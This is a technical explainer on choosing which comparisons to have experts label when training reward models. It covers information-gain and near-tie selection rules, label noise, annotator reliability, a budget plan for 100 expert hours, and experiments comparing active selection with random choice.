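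### Entropy, disagreement and information gain

Suppose there are K reward models, and model k gives proposal A a probability p_k of beating proposal B. Call the average of these probabilities p̄. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no answer with probability p is its entropy, measured in bits:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A 50% chance has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90% chance has 0.47 bits, and a certain answer has none.

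Two models might both give A a 50% chance on pair 1, while on pair 2 one gives A 90% and the other 10%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the rules score them differently.

| Selection rule | Score | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | h(p̄) | 1 | 1 |
| Committee disagreement | Variance of the p_k | 0 | 0.16 |
| Expected information gain | h(p̄) − average of h(p_k) | 0 | 0.53 |

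The highest-entropy rule scores both pairs the same because it uses only the average of the models' predictions. But a label on pair 1 wouldn't help choose between the models, since both made the same prediction. If the two models started out equally credible and the expert chose A on pair 2, the first model would be 90% likely to be the better one. Uncertainty about which model to trust would fall from 1 bit to 0.47, an information gain of 0.53 bits.

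Houlsby and colleagues call the information-gain rule BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It favours pairs for which the average prediction is uncertain but the individual models' predictions are confident. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) describe simple disagreement as the most common rule for neural networks, because information gain requires a good sample of plausible models, which takes a lot of computation to obtain.

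Some committees only count votes, which discards the models' confidence. If five models give A 51% and five give it 49%, the vote is evenly split and the pair looks as contentious as possible, but a label would provide only about 0.0003 bits of information. Houlsby and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a cluster of noisy examples at the boundary between two classes, and both the vote-counting and highest-entropy rules did badly. On many real datasets, highest entropy did as well as BALD, probably because those datasets contained little noise, but expert judgements of research contain a lot.

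### Errors and reading time

The 0.53 bits assume that the expert always identifies the better proposal. If the expert errs 20% of the time, the first model should expect a vote for A with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

and the second with probability 0.26. The gain falls to 1 − h(0.74) ≈ 0.17 bits, about a third of its former value. The rule that a label's worth is proportional to kappa gives nearly the same answer, since kappa is 0.36 for two such experts.

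This correction applies only if the models predict which proposal is really better. A model trained on experts' raw answers already predicts their mistakes, so correcting its probabilities would count the errors twice.

The buyer should also consider how long each pair takes to judge. If pair 2 takes 20 minutes, it yields about 0.5 bits per hour. Suppose that on a third pair, the models give A 80% and 20%, and the proposals are short enough to compare in eight minutes. With the same error rate, a label yields only 0.10 bits, but that is 0.7 bits per hour, so the buyer should choose the shorter pair. Counting bits per hour also favours pairs that include a proposal the expert has just read, because only the other proposal is new, though this again lets one misreading spoil several labels.

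*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out another weakness of information gain, which is that BALD selects the comparisons that are most informative about a model's parameters, whether or not they improve the predictions anyone needs. It may select bizarre proposals that a trained model would never write. The simplest protection is to fill the pool with the kind of proposals the reward model will have to score.

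### Designs that shrink a confidence region

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as novelty and feasibility. The labels then determine a confidence region, the set of weights that fit them reasonably well. Liu and colleagues give the information that one comparison adds about the weights as

p(1 − p) × Δφ Δφᵀ,

where p is the chance that A wins and Δφ lists the differences between A and B on each feature. A label tells us most when the proposals differ a lot on some feature and the outcome is still in doubt. At p = 0.5 the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.09.

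A D-optimal design selects comparisons that maximise the determinant of the summed information matrix, which minimises the volume of the confidence region. For example, suppose the information so far is 10 for novelty and 1 for feasibility, with no overlap, so the determinant is 10 × 1 = 10. An even comparison between proposals that differ by one point on novelty raises it to 10.25 × 1 = 10.25. The same difference on feasibility raises it to 10 × 1.25 = 12.5, so the design selects the feasibility comparison. This method can also plan a whole batch, and it reduces the repetition problem because a near-duplicate adds little to the determinant.

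A G-optimal design instead minimises the largest remaining uncertainty about any pair in the pool.

### The near-tie rule and its guarantee

Both designs can waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a buyer who only needs the right order should care whether a pair's confidence interval includes zero. Their rule picks the pair with the largest

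w − |g|,

where g is the estimated gap between the two scores and w is the distance from g to either end of its confidence interval. The result is the amount by which the interval must shrink before the order is clear.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Confidence interval | w − \|g\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Y | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

A rule based on width alone would select X, though X is almost certainly in the right order already. A rule based on the smallest gap would select Z, about which there is little left to learn. The near-tie rule selects Y. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) supports the same idea outside preference learning: active learning worked best with a measure of whether plausible models disagree on the most likely answer, not just on its probability.

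Zhao and Jun prove their main guarantee for a more elaborate version, which plans each round of labels in advance. With a probability the user sets, such as 95%, this version produces a model that orders every pair in the pool correctly. The number of labels it needs depends on the actual gaps, so an easy pool needs fewer than a hard one. They also show that the main term in this number is close to the minimum for any method with the same guarantee, as long as no gap is very large.

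The analysis of the simple rule covers one example, in which each of d pairs tests a different feature. One pair has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width needs d/ε² labels, because it keeps buying labels for all the pairs until the hardest is settled. The near-tie rule needs d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 labels for the width rule and 200 for the near-tie rule.

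The guarantee relies on three strong assumptions: the true reward is an exact weighted sum of the known features, experts' errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and no two outputs are exactly tied. The elaborate version also has to buy fresh labels at the end for every comparison it chose in its main rounds, which roughly doubles the cost of those rounds. Requiring every pair to be in the right order is expensive too. In the example, half of the 200 labels go to a pair on which experts choose the better output only 52.5% of the time. A developer could treat such a pair as a tie and stop buying labels for it.

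The simple rule did better than random choice in Zhao and Jun's tests on comparisons of chatbot answers. D-optimal design did well early in those tests but then levelled off, while choosing the smallest gap started slowly and caught up. In another test, with artificial data, 40 of the 100 pairs had small gaps, and those 40 all varied along the same direction. The smallest-gap rule used most of its labels on them, so it gained little information about the other 60.

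### Why close pairs can be a bad buy

Several of these rules favour pairs that the model rates as nearly equal, and experts often agree least on such pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites agreement of about 65% on the hardest comparisons of text summaries, those between two summaries from the same model. In TASTE, agreement after discussion was higher when a confident researcher had scored the pair at least two points apart.

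It can take many expert votes to tell which of two nearly equal proposals is better. If experts choose the better proposal 80% of the time, a majority vote of seven is right 97% of the time. But if they choose it only 55% of the time, it takes about 270 votes to get even a 95% chance of a correct majority. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal proposals also does little harm.

Close pairs still have some value, because a label on one pair also gives the model information about others. If experts are evenly split between a novel proposal and a feasible one, the model learns roughly how much novelty is worth in terms of feasibility. But that estimate will be wrong if the experts split because the text was confusing rather than because the proposals are equally good.

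A pair can have a predicted probability near 50% because the models haven't learned enough yet, or because of label noise that may remain however much they learn. Label noise includes both careless mistakes and lasting differences between experts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) shows that it also affects pairs that aren't close calls. In a set of 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, annotators disagreed about the winner on about 39% of pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

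Suppose one model gives paper A a 90% chance of being better than paper B, and another gives it 10%. If experts judge that kind of pair correctly only 60% of the time, a label provides 0.02 bits of information about which model is right. On a second pair, the models predict 80% and 20%, and experts are correct 80% of the time. A label on that pair provides 0.10 bits, five times as much, although the models disagree less. A buyer who assumes the same error rate for both pairs will choose the first, which is less informative.

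Estimating the two kinds of doubt separately can help. *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) tested this on five datasets where the task was to predict a number. Choosing examples by model uncertainty alone gave lower error than choosing by total uncertainty in 7 of 10 comparisons, and it helped most when the data were noisy. However, *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports that the performance of BALD, the information-gain rule, collapsed on subjective language data, while highest entropy and random choice remained stable. Judgements of research are subjective too, so a buyer should check BALD against random choice before relying on it.

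### Repeat labels and confidence reports

Repeat labels provide direct evidence about noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares how often two different annotators disagree with how often one annotator gives a different answer the second time:

disagreement between annotators − disagreement with oneself = τ / 2.

Here τ measures lasting differences between annotators as the variance of their average answers to a question, counting A as +1 and B as −1. If two experts disagree on 32% of pairs and each reverses 20% of their own answers when asked again, τ is twice the 12-point gap, or 0.24. Lasting differences would then cause 12 of the 32 points of disagreement, and inconsistency the other 20. The formula assumes that an expert's two answers are independent, so the expert should have time to forget the first one.

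With several labels per pair, a reward model can also learn which kinds of pairs are noisy. If three of four experts choose A, the training label becomes 0.75 instead of 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses such soft labels to train models that predict both a score and its spread. This method needs many repeated labels, which a small budget can't provide for every pair.

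Asking experts how sure they are is much cheaper. In a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) set aside one annotator at a time, kept the pairs on which the rest agreed, and found that stronger preferences predicted better agreement with the annotator left out. This can't show whether strong preferences come from a bigger difference in quality or from less noise, but either would make the label more reliable, so the distinction hardly matters for buying labels.

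People use confidence scales differently, though. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of visual quality, some raters never declared a tie and one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Raters who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Each expert's confidence reports therefore need to be checked against repeat labels. Reports from experts working alone may also be of little use, as they were in TASTE.

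The labelling software can also record how people read each pair, at no extra cost. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two chatbot answers. Those who switched between the answers at least twice were more likely to disagree, while those who reread were more likely to agree. The software could flag pairs with a lot of switching for a second opinion.

### Confident errors

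All these rules rely on the models' own estimates of uncertainty. If every model gives a polished but worthless proposal a 95% chance of beating a better one, the variance and the expected information gain are both zero. The experts will probably never see the pair, so no label will correct the error. Training more heads on the same language model may not help, because they share whatever it has failed to learn. RewardUQ counts such cases as "confident false" predictions, in which the two scores' confidence intervals don't overlap but the expert prefers the lower-scored output. The paper found that larger models were more overconfident.

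In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models solve each mathematics problem several times, then trained them using the most common answer as the label. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, because training reinforced wrong answers and made the next round of labels worse. Leaving out the wrong labels prevented the collapse.

Wang and colleagues then gave the models true answers to 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing those problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

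| How the problems were chosen | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true answers | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| At random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| By the entropy of the model's answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| By CARE, the paper's method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers to every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Choosing by entropy did slightly worse than random choice for two models and slightly better for the third. If a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, its answers have low entropy, so the rule misses the error.

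CARE trains a small network on the true answers it has already bought to predict whether the model's most common answer to a problem is right. For problems where that answer is probably wrong, a second network predicts how much the true answer would change the training signal, and CARE buys the answers that would change it most. It discards the other doubtful problems. Some of CARE's advantage comes from discarding them, since the random and entropy methods kept training on the model's own answers to the 80% of problems for which they hadn't bought true answers. Both methods did better without those answers.

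These problems had answers that a computer could check, so CARE's networks could learn from definite right answers, whereas an expert's label on a research proposal may be wrong. A reward model trained only on expert labels wouldn't train itself as those networks did. But a developer with few labels may be tempted to let the model label every pair it predicts with high confidence, which would create the same loop.

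Random checks can find errors that the models are confident about, but the experts' own mistakes make these checks expensive. Suppose experts label 60 random pairs on which the models are confident, and the models are wrong about three of them. If the experts are right 80% of the time, about 14 labels will contradict the models, and about 11 of those will be the experts' mistakes. If a second expert labels those 14 pairs, about four should still contradict the models, and the models will be wrong about roughly half of those. It therefore takes 74 labels to find about two errors, though each error may reveal a bias that affects thousands of pairs.

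### Which expert to ask

Experts differ in reliability, so a buyer can choose the judge as well as the pair. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which expert j has a reliability β_j:

P(expert j prefers A) = sigmoid(β_j × (r_A − r_B)).

An expert whose reliability, β, is zero guesses at random, while one with a large β nearly always picks the output with the higher reward. If the reliabilities are known, the information in a label is proportional to β² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the expert picks the higher-reward output. For a very close pair, p is near 0.5 for everyone, so an expert with a β of 2 provides four times as much information as one with a β of 1, and is good value even at twice the hourly rate. When the rewards differ by 2, the more reliable expert provides about a third less information than the other, because their answer is almost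 certain in advance. The most reliable experts should therefore judge the close pairs, where their labels provide the most information.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways to choose a pair to compare and an expert to judge it. A buyer can pick the pair first and then the best available expert for it, or score every combination of pair and expert, often by multiplying the pair's usefulness by the expert's expected performance. Scoring combinations makes more sense when experts have different specialties, because a pair may be worth buying only if a particular expert is available. Liu and colleagues have developed a method that uses a D-optimal design to choose comparisons and annotators together, and lets an annotator's reliability vary by topic.

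It is hard to know how reliable each expert is. Early estimates can be unreliable because some of the labels they are based on are false (*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, 2021). Even with a perfect answer key, 20 labels from an expert who is right 80% of the time would give an estimate with a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish this expert from one who is right 70% of the time.

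Judging experts by how often they agree with the current reward model favours those who share its mistakes. Judging them by how often they agree with other experts is better, but it still penalises anyone whose values differ from the majority's. If one or two favoured experts receive most of the pairs, the reward model learns mainly their taste. With a small budget, it is safer to divide the pairs fairly evenly at first and later make only modest changes to each expert's share.

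### A plan for 100 expert hours

At the ten minutes per proposal that the TASTE researchers spent, a comparison takes 20 minutes, so 100 hours buy 300 labels. If experts are right 80% of the time, a reasonable plan would be:

| Purpose | Hours | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random test set | 25 | 75 |
| Random starting set | 20 | 60 |
| Three chosen batches | 35 | 105 |
| Repeat labels | 20 | 60 |

The test pairs must be chosen at random, because a model's accuracy on pairs picked for being difficult is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary ones. The proposals in the test pairs should also stay out of the training data. With 75 labels, the estimate of the reward model's accuracy has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, after allowing for experts' errors. That is precise enough to distinguish a good model from a useless one, but not to show whether one batch of training comparisons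 improved the model. Using 50 hours of expert time for the test set instead of 25 would only reduce the standard error to about 7 points, and would leave far less time for labelling training pairs.

A starting set of sixty labels at a kappa of 0.36 carries about as much information as 22 error-free ones. That is too little to train a reward model from scratch, but it may be enough to start adjusting an existing one or to estimate a few weights like those Fan and colleagues used. Starting with fewer labels would make the first choices little better than random, while starting with more would leave fewer comparisons for active learning to choose.

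**Chosen batches** get the largest share because this is where selection can save money. Three batches of 35 let the buyer retrain the models twice before choosing the last batch. In each batch, 28 pairs could come from the near-tie or information-gain rule, adjusted for reading time, with a limit on how often a proposal appears. The other seven should be random. If the models are confidently wrong about a tenth of the pool, the 21 random pairs across the three batches have an 89% chance of including at least one such case. The test set can't show whether a single batch worked, so the buyer should decide on three batches in advance and not stop if the score dips.

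For 25 of the test pairs, a second expert gives a label, and the first expert labels the pair again a few weeks later. These repeat labels make the test answers more reliable and show roughly how much of the disagreement is lasting. With so few pairs, the difference between how often two experts disagree and how often one expert's label changes has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the result can rule out only the extremes. The remaining ten labels go to random pairs on which an expert contradicted a confident model prediction. There will probably be about five such pairs, so each can get two more labels.

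The buyer should collect the second experts' labels before the chosen batches, because those labels may change the plan. If agreement is close to the 53% that TASTE's researchers reached alone, all 165 training labels would be worth only about ten error-free ones, and no selection rule can make up for that. The buyer would then do better to spend the remaining hours on discussions, or to ask about something experts judge more consistently, such as the strength of a particular objection.

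## Two tests of active selection against random choice

The plan for 100 expert hours allots 35 to pairs picked by active learning. This makes sense only if the reward model learns more from those pairs than from random ones. Two experiments from 2026 tested active selection on chatbots and reached opposite conclusions. Both used AI judges instead of people, so the researchers could collect tens of thousands of labels and repeat the training under different conditions.

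### Rules that look for a large gap

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a pipeline that decides which two answers to a prompt a judge should compare. It works through about 60,000 prompts from a public collection called UltraFeedback, in batches of 64:

1. Thirty open models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each answer the prompt.
2. A reward model predicts a score for each answer and estimates how uncertain that score is.
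3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty answers.
4. A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, grades both answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The answer with the higher average wins.
5. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far.

The uncertainty estimates come from 20 small networks, as in RewardUQ. If their scores for an answer have a mean of r and a standard deviation of σ, the pipeline uses r − βσ and r + βσ as lower and upper bounds, where β is 1 or 2.

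Most of the usual selection rules favour pairs whose outcome is in doubt. Melikidze and colleagues introduced two rules that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Earlier research on chatbots had suggested that the difference between two answers matters more for training than how good either one is.

DeltaUCB picks the pair A and B with the highest value of

sigmoid(upper bound of A − lower bound of B),

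which is the chance that A wins if both scores turn out as favourably for A as the bounds allow. DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) adds some randomness. It draws a score for every answer from between that answer's bounds and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. In an invented example, four answers have these bounds:

| Answer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
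| W | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| X | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Y | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Z | −1.3 | −0.7 |

DeltaUCB picks W and Z, because 2.3 − (−1.3) = 3.6 and sigmoid(3.6) is about 0.97. DRTS picks the same pair about 96% of the time and nearly always picks X and Z otherwise. InfoMax, an older rule that picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, would pick X and Y, because X's chance of winning could be anywhere from 14% to 90%.

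### Where the savings appeared

Melikidze and colleagues trained a chatbot on each set of labelled comparisons with DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model, and tested it on four benchmarks. They also trained a new reward model on each set and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. The table shows the improvement over the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

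| How the pair was chosen | Answers graded per prompt | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four random answers against another of the four | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Best against worst of all thirty | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen 32B against Qwen 0.6B, with no judge | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
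| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labels chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than chatbots trained on 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the paper's claim that one-sixth of the labels can be enough. Reward models benefited much less, needing about 40,000 actively chosen labels, or one-third fewer, to match the full set without active selection.

The best chatbot in the table was trained without labels, on the assumption that a large Qwen model's answer was better than a tiny one's. Much of the chatbots' improvement therefore seems to come from contrasting strong models with weak ones, which requires no judgement. The same method produced the worst reward model, so the last column matters more to a developer who needs a reward model.

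The gains in that column are uncertain. When the team repeated the active runs five times, the reward models improved by an average of 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 from a single run with random pairs. The chatbots' gains held up much better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

Tuning may also have inflated the active rules' scores. The team tried 12 settings for each rule and kept the one that did best on the benchmark, while random choice had none to tune. If all 12 were equally good, the best would still beat the average by about 1.6 standard deviations by chance. For DRTS that is about 0.04, enough to explain its lead over random choice in the table, but the same effect would explain less than a third of DeltaUCB's lead. On three other collections, with 80,000 to 272,000 prompts, the new rules produced better reward models than random choice in five of six comparisons,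 by 0.02 to 0.04. The new rules probably do improve reward models, but only by a small amount.

The chatbots' gains depended heavily on which models had written the answers. In a separate test, DRTS improved the chatbot by 0.112 when selecting from all thirty models' answers, by 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest models, and by only 0.017 with the fifteen largest. The gains also depended on the training method. With two alternatives to DPO, random pairs improved the chatbot by 0.123 and 0.166 on the full dataset, not far behind DRTS at 0.158 and 0.181. However, DRTS got close to its best results with fewer labels.

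### No consistent gain in online training

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online training. In each round, the model being trained writes answers, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the model trains on those labels. The team trained four models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions, using 10,000 examples for each goal.

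Their selection rule first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the model's answers are least predictable. Among the answers to those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. In DPO, an answer's implied reward depends on how much more likely the model is to write it now than before training.

The judges were DeBERTa, an old and fairly weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three versions of GPT-5. The team measured how often each judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. They also checked whether training had reduced the model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

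Random choice had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of goal, model and judge. It led in all six combinations with GPT-5 judges, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Each cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random choice.

One apparent benefit of active selection was that it avoided the collapse Gemma-2B sometimes suffered when trained for harmlessness on random pairs. In one such collapse, with Beaver as the judge, the model's answers shrank from about 206 characters to none, while its win rate rose above 70%. Over three runs with this judge, random choice reduced Gemma's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 percentage points (standard deviation 15.9), which would be consistent with one run losing about 28 points and two losing almost nothing. With active selection,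 accuracy hardly changed.

The benefit did not appear in instruction-following, where each method of choosing pairs had three combinations with average losses of more than 9 points. Over all 27 combinations, random choice had six losses of that size and active selection had three. If both methods were equally risky, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time.

### Why the results differ

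| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Large gap, allowing for uncertainty | Unpredictable prompts, then large gap |
| Source of the predicted gap | Separate reward model | The model in training |
| Candidate answers | Thirty models of very different sizes | Several answers from one model |
| Labeller | One large AI judge | Six AI judges, from weak to strong |
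| Measure of success | Benchmarks for chatbots and reward models | Judge's preference and benchmark accuracy |

Both experiments used rules that favour large gaps, so the different results probably come mainly from the candidate answers. With DRTS, the winning answers averaged 4.75 out of 5 and the losing ones 1.97, while random pairs from the same thirty models had a gap of less than one point. When one model writes all the answers, they are more alike, and no rule can pick a pair with a large gap if none exists. The small gain from the fifteen largest models is consistent with this explanation, although Melikidze and colleagues didn't test random choice on that smaller pool.

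The quality of the predictions may also matter. DRTS and DeltaUCB started with a language model that other researchers had already trained as a strong reward model. In online training, the implied rewards all start at zero because the model hasn't changed yet, so they provide little basis for the early choices of pairs within a prompt.

The labellers and measures of success seem less important. Random choice was also ahead with the GPT-5 judges, so weak judges can't explain the lack of a gain from active selection. DRTS's lead over random choice doesn't depend on a single benchmark. The largest improvements came from AlpacaEval 2, which tests general chat, but without it the chatbot still improved by 0.083 with DRTS and 0.036 with random pairs. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the explanation is tentative.

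A developer training a model to write research proposals is in much the same position as Oh and colleagues, since one strong model would write all the candidates. In TASTE, where one model wrote every proposal, most received similar scores. Adding proposals from weak models would create larger gaps between scores, but the reward model would learn little from those proposals about choosing between two good ones.

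### When the extra computing matters

How much the 20-fold overhead matters depends on the price of a label. Melikidze and colleagues needed about 600 hours of GPU time to grade 1.8 million answers, or 1.2 seconds each. If an hour on a GPU costs $3, grading a pair of answers costs about 0.2 cents, and the extra 172 seconds per cycle in the study by Oh and colleagues would cost about 14 cents.

Suppose a random label costs L and active selection adds c to the price of each label. Active selection then saves money only if it reduces the number of labels needed by more than

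c / (L + c).

If each cycle produced only one label, c would be 14 cents. If labels cost 0.2 cents each, active selection would then have to avoid almost 99% of them to pay for itself. With expert labels at $100 each, it would have to avoid only 0.14%.

If active selection teaches the model no more than random choice does, it saves nothing on the $30,000 cost of 300 expert labels. If the chosen labels are 20% less informative than random ones, the buyer in effect loses $6,000, however little the computing costs.

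### Gains that disappeared with human labels

Zhou and Biyik tested active selection with 60 labels, a number much closer to what a buyer of expert judgements could afford. Their reward models compared short recordings of simulated robots moving. In the main experiment, a program chose the better recording in each pair according to a known reward, and roughly 5–15% of its labels were wrong. The models started with eight labels, and the information-gain rule then selected 60 more pairs to label from a pool of 150,000.

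The researchers tried five methods of estimating uncertainty on 12 tasks. With three of the methods, active selection clearly helped the reward model learn to predict preferences faster. The largest gain was 0.12, for an ensemble of separate networks. The researchers' own method gained only 0.01, which could be chance, and another method did slightly worse with active selection.

Their method still learned faster than the ensemble. When both used active selection, it scored 0.05 higher, so even with randomly chosen pairs it would have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with actively chosen ones. The better learning method therefore helped more than the better choice of pairs. The faster learning had little practical effect, because robots trained with the different reward models performed about equally well.

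The researchers then replaced the simulated labels with labels from crowd workers, and no active version beat its random counterpart. They think this was because the workers had different preferences, while the method assumes a single annotator.

Active selection could lose its advantage over random choice when annotators have different priorities. Suppose one expert values novelty most and another values feasibility. If the model's weighting of the two is uncertain, the selection rule pairs a novel but risky proposal with a safe but dull one. The first expert chooses the novel proposal, which shifts the model towards novelty. The second sees a similar pair and chooses the safe proposal, which shifts the model back. The uncertainty is then about the same as before, so the rule may keep selecting the same kind of pair.

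In an invented case, the two experts apply different standards to 30% of pairs. Sixty random labels would include about 42 on pairs where the experts share a standard. If the active rule put 70% of its 60 labels on the disputed pairs, only 18 would be left for the others, and the model would learn the shared standard less than half as fast. Once there were enough labels to show that the disputed pairs are evenly split, the information-gain rule should stop choosing them, while the highest-entropy rule would keep choosing them.

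Learning separate weights for each expert, as Fan and colleagues did, would reduce the problem, but it may need more labels than a small budget allows.

The result with crowd workers has other possible explanations. Their labels may have been noisier than the simulated ones, or may have reflected things that the reward models couldn't represent. None of the models learned to predict the human labels well, so active selection had little to improve. Repeating the test with many labels from one person would show whether the mixture of annotators caused the result.

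### What may not carry over to research

No published experiment seems to have compared active selection with random choice using real experts' judgements of research. The closest is a drug discovery study, *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023), in which 35 Novartis chemists chose between pairs of molecules. Active learning selected the pairs in batches of 1,000, and the chemists gave more than 5,000 labels.

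The model's score for predicting the chemists' choices rose from 0.60 after 1,000 labels to more than 0.74 after 5,000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a small, fixed set of earlier comparisons, the score stopped improving after about 3,000 labels. A model can therefore learn a useful amount from actively chosen expert labels, but the results include no matching curve for randomly chosen pairs, so they can't show whether active learning saved the chemists any time.

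Choung and colleagues also measured agreement in two preliminary rounds. Kappa was 0.40 and 0.32 between chemists, and about 0.6 when a chemist judged the same pair twice. If the choices were balanced, chemists disagreed with each other on 30–34% of pairs and with their own earlier answers on about 20%. Lasting differences between chemists would then explain a third or more of their disagreement with each other, enough to make the problem of several annotators a concern for experts too.

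Any estimate of how many expert labels active learning would save on research therefore comes from much cheaper labels. Several things could go wrong when a buyer applies it to experts:

- The reward model may predict the gaps badly. DRTS and DeltaUCB relied on one that was already good at judging chatbot answers, while even the best model in TASTE did only a little better than chance on safety proposals.
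- Experts are less consistent than an AI judge. If they often contradict one another, a few of their labels may mislead the model about which pairs to choose next.
- The budget may be too small. The saving in chatbot training appeared at 5,000 labels or more, which would cost about $490,000 at TASTE's $98 per usable pair.
- A buyer can't tune the selection rule in the same way. Melikidze and colleagues graded every answer in advance and could rerun the selection with different settings, but with experts each new setting would require new labels.
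- Better predictions may not lead to better research, just as faster learning did not lead to better robots.

Researchers could test much of this without paying for new labels. They would take proposals that experts have already rated, hide the ratings, and reveal only those for the proposals a selection rule picks. One model would be trained on these ratings and a second on the same number chosen at random, and both would be evaluated on the same test. The ratings collected by Gu and colleagues suit this well because both researchers rated the same ideas, which came from five models of very different strengths. The test could therefore compare one annotator with two, and a wide range of idea quality with a narrow one. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes another possible source, the comparisons between AI-generated hypotheses used to train reward models,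 in which each scientist rated five hypotheses.
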